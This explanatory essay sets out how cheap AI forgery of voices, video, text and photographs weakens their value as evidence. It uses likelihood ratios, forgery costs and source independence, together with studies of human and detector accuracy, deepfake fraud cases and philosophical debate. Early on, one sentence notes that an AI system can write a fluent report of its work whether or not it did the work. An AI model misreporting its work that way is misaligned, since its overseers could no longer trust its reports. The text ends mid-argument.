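# Which evidence stays trustworthy when AI can imitate voice, video and text

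## How cheap forgery weakens evidence

Generative AI models produce speech, images, video and text on request, and people can no longer reliably tell the best of this output from recordings of real people and events. VALL-E, a speech model, can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of audio, according to *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025). The cost of faking a one-minute video of a person talking to a camera also fell by several orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2026, according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026).

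Banks, courts, newspapers and families have long treated a familiar voice or a film of an event as good grounds for belief. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that many institutions designed their procedures for a world in which certain proofs were informative because they were hard to fabricate. As fabrication gets easier, people have to rely on other verification channels (ways to check a claim), such as a meeting in person, a call to a number already on file, a digitally signed recording or a public register. Forgers can attack these too, but some are much harder to attack than others. People who supervise AI systems face a similar problem, because a system can write a fluent report of its work whether or not it did the work.

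### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind. A ratio of 100 strongly favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

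The ratio acts on odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with an 80 percent chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, part of a text on forensic evidence, gives the rule for updating them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The rule determines only how far the evidence should move the odds, so the choice of prior odds is a matter of judgement.

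Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman in an accounts department takes a call from someone who sounds like her boss and wants an urgent payment to a new account. In her experience, four out of five calls making such a request in his name are genuine, so her prior odds are 4 to 1. Her boss sounds like himself on 98 percent of his calls, with colds and bad lines accounting for the rest. Before voice cloning, perhaps one impostor in a hundred could imitate him well enough to fool her. The likelihood ratio of a familiar voice was then 0.98 / 0.01 = 98, and her posterior odds were 392 to 1. If cloning becomes so easy that 70 impostors in a hundred sound right, the ratio drops to 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4 and the posterior odds to 5.6 to 1, a probability of about 85 percent. Hearing the voice now raises the probability that the call is genuine by only about five percentage points, from 80 percent,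 even though her boss sounds the same as before and her hearing is no worse.

Easier voice cloning also attracts more impostors. If half of all such calls are now fraudulent, her prior odds are 1 to 1, and the familiar voice raises them only to 1.4 to 1, or 58 percent. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) describe both effects in scientific research, where generative models can produce convincing results that reflect nothing real. Genuine results nearly always look convincing, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is already close to 1 and can barely rise. Forgery weakens the evidence almost entirely by raising the denominator, the probability that a false claim looks convincing. They argue that higher resolution and greater fluency therefore add no evidence.

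A voice that sounds wrong is still evidence of an impostor. The boss sounds unlike himself on 2 calls in 100, while impostors using a clone of his voice sound unlike him on 30. That ratio of 1 to 15 lowers the odds that the caller is the boss from 4 to 1 to roughly 1 to 4. The employee can still hang up on a bad imitation, but a voice that sounds right is no longer enough to reassure her.

Even a large ratio has to be combined with the prior odds. If the caller had claimed to be the governor of the central bank, and she put the prior odds that this was true at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 98 would still leave odds of about 1 to 10. Inferring "this is probably no impostor" from "an impostor would rarely sound this good" ignores the prior odds, a tempting error that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

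The bottom of the ratio, the chance that an impostor passes, also depends on who the impostors are. A bored teenager and a gang with a script and a week to prepare have different chances, and a single figure such as 70 percent averages over them. Two people who disagree about the figure may have different impostors in mind.

### Four questions inside "is it real?"

A likelihood ratio always belongs to one particular claim, and "is it real?" runs at least four claims together:

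- Who is speaking?
- Is the file unaltered?
- Did the event happen?
- Is what the speaker claims true?

Verifying one fact about a piece of evidence can leave others uncertain. For example, an unaltered video may show a staged scene, and an honest, correctly identified witness may be mistaken.

In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, the group's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller posing as a senior partner at a major law firm then confirmed the instruction, according to Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026), which relays a Reuters story based on two people close to the matter. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026)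 reports that the fraudsters used an AI-cloned voice. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts. The bank sent €95 million. It has recovered more than half, and about €36 million is still missing.

The order that reached the finance department came from the real chairman, Molesini, and nobody had to tamper with it on the way. But Messina had never made the request behind it, and the claim that the group needed the money for a foreign deal was false. If the staff had called Molesini on a number they knew, he would have confirmed the order in good faith. That call would have had an enormous likelihood ratio as evidence that he wanted the transfer. As evidence that Intesa needed the money, its ratio would have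 been limited by how hard he was to fool, since he would have given the same answer whether he was deceived or well informed.

The same distinction limits detection software, however often it works. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that a detector can help show where an output came from but not whether it is true, since a machine may have written a correct statement and a person may have made a convincing fake by hand.

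### What a forgery costs

Forgery cost is what someone must spend in money, time, skill and risk to produce a piece of evidence when the claim is false. It largely decides the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. A forger who weighs gains against costs will make an attempt when

chance of success × value of the deception > forgery cost

and will leave it alone otherwise. Evidence therefore keeps its weight only where faking it costs the forger more than the deception is worth, counting the chance that the attempt fails.

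To take another invented example, suppose one fraudulent call in a thousand succeeds. If each call needs a skilled mimic and careful research at €20,000, the fraud is profitable only for prizes above €20 million. At €100 a call, it is profitable for anything above €100,000. A prize the size of Fideuram's was worth the attempt at either price, but the lower price exposes mid-sized firms and households that used to be protected because nobody would go to the trouble. A familiar voice may still be decent evidence for a claim too small to justify even a cheap call, such as a €50 expense.

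Attackers also pay some costs only once and can spread them over many targets. Ferrara describes attackers who generate thousands of variants of a message or a persona and test which ones work. A script and a set of cloned voices that cost €100,000 to prepare come to €10 per victim over ten thousand victims, so a defence that looks too expensive to beat for a single target may be cheap to beat across many. A cheaper tool lowers the forger's risk only to the extent that it makes the forger harder to find, and some forgers are still found. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports charges against three people over the theft of about $129 million.

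The inequality doesn't cover every case. A government or an angry former spouse may value a deception far more than any money that changes hands, so a cost that deters thieves may not deter them. Honest mistakes also produce false evidence, so a channel that is very expensive to forge can still be wrong because someone misread a form.

How hard evidence is to fake also depends on how it is checked. Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example from neuroscience, where researchers use a person's brain activity to reconstruct the picture that person was looking at. If the test is whether the reconstruction looks realistic, they suppose that a genuine one passes 95 percent of the time and a spurious one 90 percent, because an image generator fills in plausible detail by itself. A genuine reconstruction is then only about 1.06 times as likely to pass as a spurious one. If the test is instead whether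 the same image can be matched to the true picture among a hundred candidates, a genuine one passes about 90 percent of the time and a spurious one about 1 percent, a ratio of 90. The generator can make an image realistic without information from the brain, but matching it to the right picture still requires that information. Economists study tests that are easy to pass honestly and hard to pass dishonestly under the name of signalling theory.

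### When two sources count as two

People usually make up for weak evidence by gathering more. If two sources are independent, meaning that one forger or one error could not easily produce both, their likelihood ratios multiply.

A source that always confirms a true claim and wrongly confirms a false one with probability 0.1 has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10. Two independent sources of this kind both confirm a false claim with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a combined ratio of 100. If a single forger runs both, however, the second source confirms whenever the first does, so the probability stays at 0.1, the ratio stays at 10, and the second confirmation adds no evidence.

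Usually nobody knows which situation they are in. Let s be the probability that one forger runs both sources, given that the claim is false. Then

P(both confirm, claim false) = s × 0.1 + (1 − s) × 0.01

With an even chance of a shared forger, this comes to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, and the ratio is 1 / 0.055, or about 18. That is much lower than the figure near 55, halfway between 10 and 100, that many people would guess. It is lower because the calculation averages the probabilities rather than the ratios, and the shared-forger case contributes 0.05 of the 0.055.

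A third source with the same error rate changes the last term to (1 − s) × 0.001, and each further source shrinks it again. The term s × 0.1 does not change, so the ratio can never exceed 1 / (s × 0.1), no matter how many sources are added.

| Chance that one forger runs every source | Ratio, two sources | Ratio, three sources | Ceiling, any number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
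| 1% | 92 | 503 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 53 | 92 | 100 |
| 50% | 18 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If there is an even chance that the same forger produced all the confirmations, a third adds little. Finding out whether the first two are independent is much more useful. The same applies to several faces on one video call. Ferrara recounts a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, in which an employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers. The criminals had fabricated the whole meeting from public video and voice material, so all the colleagues on the call amounted to one source.

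Several pieces of evidence can fail together even when nobody has forged anything. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how likely a suspect is to be guilty when every witness picks him from a police line-up. Using an experiment in which witnesses missed a guilty suspect 48 percent of the time, they estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They assumed even odds of guilt at the start and a 1 percent chance that the police had run the line-up so badly that 90 percent of witnesses would choose the suspect, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt peaks below 95 percent at three unanimous witnesses and drops below 60 percent by ten.

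The fall happens because real witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person, so all ten are much more likely to pick the same person if the line-up is biased than if it is fair. In the forger example, genuine sources always confirm, so extra confirmations eventually stop helping but never weaken the evidence. Most human testimony is more like the line-up, so a set of accounts with no discrepancies deserves some suspicion. Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, which required a court to acquit a defendant in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict.

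Sources can also partly overlap. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a simple model in which n results whose errors have a correlation of r provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand results provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

In Scots criminal law, one witness alone cannot prove a crucial fact, and corroboration has to come from a second independent source, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes, quoting a standard textbook. It takes work to establish that the second source is independent, and a forger has every reason to supply one that only looks independent.

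Molesini's fraudsters did this with the law-firm call. In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, the commentator Brinsa describes a similar scheme, the one behind the $129 million indictment. In October 2024 an employee at a large New York investment bank received an email written as if by the chief executive, with a nondisclosure agreement attached and the name of an outside lawyer to call. Anyone who rang the lawyer was checking the forgers' message with the forgers, so s was close to 1. If an employee asked whether colleagues had signed the agreement, the fake lawyer's script was to say that the boss had expected the question and nobody else had signed yet. That reply made it awkward to ask colleagues, whose answers would have been independent. Prosecutors say the group was after about $2.85 million from the bank. The employee authorised the wire, but the back office, which the forgers did not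 control, stopped it.

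## What people and software can tell from the content alone

Researchers can measure the likelihood ratio of "it looks real to me" by showing people a mix of genuine and generated items, then dividing the share of genuine items they accept as real by the share of generated items they accept. In recent tests of video, voices, text and photographs, most of these ratios fall between 1 and 3. If the odds start out even, a ratio of 3 raises the probability that an item is genuine to 75 percent, and 1.5 raises it to 60 percent.

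### Video

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, built a test around one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, which is the usual form of an official statement. They took 271 real clips, had an AI model describe each scene in words, and gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. For some of the 2,420 fakes, the generator also received the first frame of the real clip. Every clip lasted five seconds and had no sound. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged a sample. They recognised 76.0 percent of the real clips and 52.6 percent of the fakes, so they accepted the other 47.4 percent of the fakes as real:

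0.760 / 0.474 ≈ 1.6

Assuming equal numbers of real and fake clips, a clip that the volunteers judged fake was about 2.2 times as likely to be fake as real, so a judgment of "fake" was slightly stronger evidence than a judgment of "real". The same volunteers also judged clips from CelebDF++, an older collection of swapped and animated faces. They recognised 75.5 percent of the real clips and 74.5 percent of the fakes, so a clip they judged real was about 3 times as likely to be real as fake. With the newer generators, that ratio was roughly half as large, almost entirely because the volunteers accepted more fakes.

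The average of 1.6 covers very different generators:

| Generator | Fakes accepted as real | Ratio of "it looks real" |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, starting from a still image | 74.8% | 1.02 |
| Wan 2.2, starting from a still image | 66.4% | 1.1 |
| Veo 3.1, from text | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| Kling 3.0, from text | 41.5% | 1.8 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 23.5% | 3.2 |

A forger can choose which generator to use, so the top row of the table matters more than the average. Viewers accepted the fakes in that row about as often as they accepted real footage, though the result rests on only 107 judgements. LTX 2.3 is an open model that takes about three minutes to make a clip on one data-centre chip. The forger also needs a still image of the target, which is not hard to find for a politician or a chief executive.

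Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, got a similar average from different material. They showed 87 people 36 silent clips of natural scenery, historical scenes and film-like scenes, each eight to twelve seconds long. Viewers recognised 64 percent of the real clips and, averaged over three methods of generation, 57 percent of the fakes, for a ratio of about 1.5. But they caught 79 percent of the clips animated from a still image, the method that fooled people most in DF26, and only 43 percent of those made from text alone. Sarfraz and colleagues animated their stills with an earlier model from Lightricks, the company behind LTX 2.3. A tip such as "animated photographs are easy to spot" can therefore go out of date with the next release. Viewers recognised only 48 percent of the real scenery clips as real.

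People did a little better on footage of disasters and other crises. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 1,812 real and 16,038 generated videos, and could consult a sheet of 16 stills from each one. They were right on 71.9 percent of the real videos and 60.3 percent of the generated ones. Some of the remaining answers were "uncertain", so reviewers were at least 1.8 times as likely to call a real video real as to call a generated one real.

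### Voices

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements about whether clips were real. The clips were genuine speech and the output of 138 speech systems. The game copied one from 2021 that had 472 players and 13 systems. Between the two games, the share of fakes that players caught barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but the share of genuine speech they accepted fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Genuine speech was 2.7 times as likely as fake speech to be judged real in the first game, and 2.2 times as likely in the second. Most of that fall came from listeners rejecting more real voices, whereas in the video tests the share of fakes judged real had changed.

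Müller and Choong interpret the drop as growing distrust of recorded speech, but some of it may have come from the test itself. Two of the three collections that supplied the genuine speech in 2026 did not exist in 2021. Hearing better fakes in the same session can also make people doubt real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners. The group that heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which imitated nobody in particular, called 81 percent of the human voices human. The group that heard them mixed with clones of the human speakers called only 62 percent human.

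Listeners judged the clones to be human almost as often as the real voices they copied. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech using ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In the first experiment, listeners called 58 percent of the clones human, and they called real voices human 1.07 times as often. In a second experiment, which presented all three kinds of voice together, they called 70 percent of clones and 72 percent of real voices human, a ratio of 1.03. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which may have taken away some clues.

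Müller and Choong's steady average for fakes also includes fakes from many older systems that a fraudster would have little reason to use. Players caught about 75 percent of the fakes from one older family of systems but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services, where the ratio was 1.7.

Somebody who answers the phone usually wants to know whether the caller is who he claims to be, which is a different question from whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without telling them that some of the voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83 percent of the time when the second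 was a clone of the first speaker's voice, and 11 percent of the time when it came from a different person with a similar voice.

From these medians, recognising the voice has a ratio of roughly 9 (1.00 / 0.11) against a human impostor who happens to sound similar, and roughly 1.2 (1.00 / 0.83) against a clone. The invented employee in the previous section, whose boss's clones fooled her 70 percent of the time, did slightly better. A separate group of 300 listeners, asked whether single voices were real or AI-generated, correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real ones and 60.8 percent of the clones, for a ratio of 1.7. They did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech.

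In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by AI voices. The listeners were right 37.5 percent of the time. This looks worse than guessing partly because "unsure" answers counted as wrong. But a measure of how well listeners distinguished the two kinds of voice, adjusted for any tendency to favour one answer, was close to zero. Listeners took pauses and "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the scripts for both kinds of voice contained the same hesitations, so hearing one was not evidence of either. The nine listeners who had taken part in security awareness programmes got about 40 percent right.

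### Text

People are at least as bad at recognising machine-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. All three results for voices were reliably above chance, as were three of seven for images, but only two of 24 for text were. Ramos counted each rater as a single observation, so a small study was unlikely to produce a reliable result even if its raters had some skill. Still, different kinds of reader have found AI text hard to recognise. Twenty experienced surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own field 54 percent of the time. Among 63 German university lecturers, 57 percent of judgements on AI text and 64 percent of those on human text were correct, so they were about 1.5 times as likely to judge a text human-written when a person had written it as when AI had. Detection software did only slightly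 better than chance on the same texts.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements on news text from six families of language models and likewise concluded that readers could not distinguish it from human writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for a human 77 percent of the time, even after chatting with it for five minutes.

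Some readers are much better than others at spotting AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the words that gave it away. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written answers to an online survey, and their verdicts mostly matched those of automated checks. The paper suggests that the raters succeeded because the respondents had made little effort to hide their use of AI, but a forger would try to hide it.

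Losing the ability to recognise machine text matters less than losing the ability to recognise a voice, because how a text reads was never strong evidence. Anyone could type a letter in someone else's name long before language models existed. Readers trusted a letter because of its signature, how it reached them, or details that only the supposed writer knew. Good prose did suggest an educated and careful author, but Ramos points out that applicants who could pay for professional editing already had that advantage.

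Judging whether a text is true can be easier than judging who or what wrote it. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) asked participants about both the origin and the truth of AI-generated items. They recognised only 44.6 percent of the true items as AI-written, but correctly judged 65.8 percent of them to be true. They recognised 58.6 percent of the false items as AI-written and correctly judged 75.1 percent of them to be false. If true and false items are equally common, an AI-written item that participants judged true is about 2.6 times as likely to be true as false (0.658 / 0.249). Readers can compare a claim with what they already know, whoever or whatever wrote it.

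### Photographs offered as evidence

Many disputes depend on a photograph of a thing, such as a dented car or a spoiled meal. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic pictures like those people send to insurers, shops and small-claims tribunals, and had six image generators each make a counterpart to every picture. They showed 136 adults without forensic training ten real and ten synthetic pictures each. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, participants correctly identified 64.2 percent of the real pictures and 65.4 percent of the synthetic ones, so they judged real pictures to be real about 1.9 times as often as synthetic ones. That ratio was 1.2 for the most convincing generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and about 9 for the least convincing, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus.

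People rejected 51.3 percent of real receipts, often because of creases and crooked print, which are normal on thermal paper. With damaged electronics, they accepted 43.1 percent of the fakes. A shop that relies on its staff to spot fakes by eye would turn away some honest customers and pay some false claims.

Participants' accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30 percent when they felt unsure to 82 percent when they felt completely certain, so a confident judgement deserves more weight than the average suggests. Slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth, with a median of 12 seconds, were right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for the slowest fifth, with a median of two minutes. Harder pictures probably took longer to judge, and the extra time did not resolve the doubt.

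### Why software fails on new generators

Developers train a detector on many real and fake items, and it learns whatever statistical differences separate them. Those differences depend on the generators that made the fakes, and a new generator may not produce them.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50 percent. The nine scored between 76 and 94 percent on CelebDF++, which also contains manipulated faces, but between 44 and 70 percent on DF26, where the generator had produced the whole scene. One detector scored 14 percent on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than the real footage.

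To find out how much of the failure came from old training data, the researchers retrained the best of the nine detectors on clips from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score rose from 67 to 97 percent on Grok Imagine and from 77 to 96 percent on Google's Veo 3.1, although the training included no clips from either. Its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70 percent. Retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average score across all generators. Recent training clips can restore much of the lost performance, but the benefit depends on which generator produced them, and a forger can switch to a new generator before anyone has trained a detector on its output. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which detectors did about 50 percent worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks.

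At first sight, speech detectors do much better. The detector Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent in 2021. Synthetic speech might leave usable traces because, as Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) explain in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, speech models tend to drift towards an average voice and lose features that come from one person's throat and mouth. The models can also slip into a different accent on rare words, and they often miss habits such as a creaky voice or lengthening syllables at the end of a phrase.

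Yet Sun and colleagues judge that voice detection still lags behind the detection of fake images and video. This is compatible with the high score, which came from an easier test. Müller and Choong used an in-house detector trained partly on internal data, whereas the video detectors were trained only on a 2019 collection. Müller and Choong's detector also did worse on some newer systems. It caught 83.7 percent of the fakes from speech models that, like VALL-E, build up sound piece by piece, as chatbots build up text. The other 16.3 percent passed, so real speech is at most about 6 times (1 / 0.163) as likely to pass as this kind of fake.

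Even 94.5 percent accuracy is less useful than it sounds when fakes are rare. Suppose the detector is equally accurate on real and fake speech, and one call in a thousand is synthetic. A fake call is about 17 times as likely as a real one to trigger an alarm (0.945 / 0.055), so an alarm raises the odds that a call is fake from 1:999 to about 1:58. More than 98 percent of flagged calls would still be genuine. The same alarm would be valuable on calls that already look suspicious.

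An alarm from software can also be much stronger evidence than a pass. Tan and colleagues tested four general-purpose AI models, and none labelled any of the 200 real photographs synthetic. With a sample that size, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 1.5 percent. The models caught 44 percent of the fakes on average, so an alarm was at least 29 times as likely for a fake as for a real picture. A pass was only 1.8 times as likely for a real picture as for a fake, and only 1.06 times when the fakes came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Three specialised detectors caught fewer fakes than the general-purpose models did. The best caught 9.2 percent of the 1,200 fakes, and one caught none.

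Asking several models adds limited evidence because they often miss the same pictures. All four missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes, which gives a unanimous pass a ratio of 2.6. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed about 10 percent, and the ratio would have been 10. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors. For example, all four models confidently accepted a synthetic picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Combining people with software would still leave some errors, since both were wrong on 15.2 percent of the pictures.

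### What the experiments leave out

In most of these tests, people knew that fakes were present, and about half of the items were fake. People who are not expecting a fake accept far more of them. Ramos describes a study of 21 women in which those who knew beforehand that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85 percent of the time, and those who did not know were right 52 percent of the time. In another study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, viewers identified 21.6 percent of AI-generated videos with a warning label and 10.7 percent without one. If 89.3 percent of unlabeled fakes pass as real, the ratio of real videos that pass to fakes that pass cannot exceed 1 / 0.893, or 1.12, when each is measured as a share of its own kind. The laboratory ratios are probably too high for someone who is not on guard.

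Other omissions make these figures too low. DF26 had no sound, and its fakes lasted only five seconds. Barrington and colleagues cite research on political speeches in which people separated real from fabricated recordings at least 80 percent of the time. Most of that audience knew the speakers well, while Barrington's listeners had heard each speaker for only a few seconds. A daughter who has listened to her father for thirty years might notice a wrong turn of phrase that a stranger would miss, though she might miss it too if she were frightened and the line was bad.

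The tests also present each item without its context. Tan and colleagues note that their participants had no case file, testimony or history of the parties, and could not zoom in. An insurance clerk with the same photograph of a dented car can ask for a second picture from another angle, look up the customer's earlier claims or send someone to see the car.

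## Whether recordings can still settle disputes

Philosophers and legal scholars have debated since about 2018 how deepfakes (AI-generated recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did) affect public knowledge. Most of the main arguments date from 2020 to 2023, when many fakes still looked crude and writers had to imagine convincing ones. In a recent test, viewers judged the most convincing generated clips to be real about as often as they did real footage, so some of these arguments now look stronger and others weaker.

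Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, made the argument that most of the others answer. It has four premises:

- People can reasonably take one another's word, because a speaker who misleads others risks a reputation as a liar or a fool.
- Recordings add to this pressure. They can expose a false statement, and people take more care when they know that someone might be recording.
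- Recordings can correct testimony (whatever people learn by being told) because they are a stronger kind of evidence than testimony.
- Once everyone knows that recordings are easy to fake, they lose that extra strength.

If all four premises are true, easy forgery also makes people's testimony less reliable, even about events that nobody has faked a recording of. The critics mostly dispute the last three premises.

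### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini calls recordings an epistemic backstop, meaning that they correct false testimony and discourage people from giving it. Her main example of correction is Watergate. For months in 1974, President Richard Nixon denied any foreknowledge of the cover-up, and his aides repeated his denials publicly. He then handed over a June 1972 tape from his own secret recording system, on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

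Rini thinks the effect on people who only might be on tape matters more. In 2017 President Donald Trump fired James Comey, the director of the FBI. Comey said he was fired for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted on Twitter that he might have tapes of their conversations, then admitted he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey. He presumably knew that Nixon had taped his own office, so he had a strong reason to tell the truth in case Trump had done the same.

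Rini suspects that people lie less than they did before recording became common, but she supports this with examples rather than measurements. She also limits the claim to public events, because most people don't expect to be recorded at home. Even genuine footage can mislead. The Zapruder film of President Kennedy's assassination in 1963 helped investigators choose between conflicting accounts from a large crowd. According to a later theory that Rini mentions, it also misled them, because they assumed it covered every shot when the first was fired before the camera was running.

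Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, doubts that correcting testimony requires a stronger kind of evidence. People can also check several speakers' accounts against one another, and if that works well enough, it would be no disaster for video to become only as trustworthy as testimony. Comparing accounts works best for events with many independent witnesses. A private conversation between two people leaves only two accounts, often with opposite interests behind them, so a recording of it is hard to replace.

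### Whether a recording is stronger than someone's word

In a Berlin gallery, Rini saw an 1857 painting of the ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited, and felt that something was wrong. A photograph later showed her that the painter had used an impossible viewpoint. She believed the photograph because a camera records what is in front of it whatever the photographer thinks, while a painting is shaped by the painter's taste. Following the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, she treats a painting as a kind of testimony and a photograph as closer to seeing for oneself. If anyone can make a video of anything, viewers have to trust whoever made it, so video becomes a kind of testimony too.

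Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on other people. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, built and maintained it, without knowing who they are. Someone who believes a news photograph likewise depends on photographers and editors to follow certain rules, and on their profession to punish those who don't. Deepfakes break these rules, but so do misleading edits, old footage with new captions and clips played at the wrong speed, and people have still learned a great deal from video. He therefore expects deepfakes to make video less reliable, but not a different kind of evidence.

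He supports this with a history of photographic fakery. William Mumler made photographs of "spirits" by exposing the same plate more than once. In 1869, after his trial, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. He photographed the empty streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and labelled the results with dates and names. American newspapers routinely retouched photographs in the late nineteenth century, and in the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite pictures of current scandals. News photography became more trustworthy when photographers committed to accuracy as a professional standard and began to use "faker" as an insult.

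This history also weakens one of Rini's replies. She argues that Photoshop did so little harm because people who doubted a photograph could ask for a video of the same event, whereas video has no similar backup. But newspaper photographs gained public trust in the early twentieth century, when most events weren't filmed, so a medium can recover from widespread fakery without a better recording to check it against.

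However, the professional rules restrained people with names, employers and careers to lose, and they do little to deter someone who posts a generated clip anonymously. Fakers also work much faster now than Appert did. Rini describes how Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused in 2016 of grabbing a reporter's arm. The campaign answered that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured it, and reporters then found two videos from different angles. The videos were convincing partly because nobody could quickly have faked footage to fit a new accusation. Habgood-Coote thought such fakes were still hard to make, and cited clumsy ones of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from 2022. Later generators have made that part of his case outdated. His historical point still holds, but it supports trust in certain publishers more than trust in video generally.

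### How fakes weaken genuine recordings

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that fakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He compares genuine videos to venomous coral snakes, which have brightly coloured bands, and fakes to harmless king snakes with similar bands. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains that the information in the bands depends on how likely a venomous snake is to have them and how likely a harmless one is. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If every venomous snake in a forest has bands and 1 in 100 harmless snakes does, the ratio is 100. If mimics spread until 25 in 100 harmless snakes have bands, the ratio falls to 4, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

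Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false alarms of this kind but think the damage could still be negligible. They use a richer model from biology, in which several mechanisms keep signals mostly honest even when mimics exist, and argue that the same mechanisms protect photographs and video. The table lists four of these mechanisms and the effect of cheap generation on each.

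| What keeps a signal honest | Example in animals | Video, now that generation is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Common interest | Nestlings beg when they are hungry, and their parents want them fed | Still works between people who want the same thing |
| Physical limits | A spider shakes a rival's web, and the strength of the vibration depends on its weight | Mostly gone, since a generator needs no real scene |
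| Cost of faking | A weak peacock cannot spare the energy for a showy tail | Far lower than before |
| Punishment | Rhesus monkeys harass one that finds food without calling the others | Still works where people can identify the forger |

Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that some of the mechanisms may be losing their effect. Physical limits and cost have weakened most, because they depended on convincing footage being hard to produce without filming a real event. Common interest and punishment depend on the sender, so they help a viewer only if she knows who sent the recording.

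They also point out that animals may keep responding to a signal with many mimics if mistakes are cheap. A bee should visit a flower when

chance that it is real × gain from a real one > chance that it is fake × loss from a fake one

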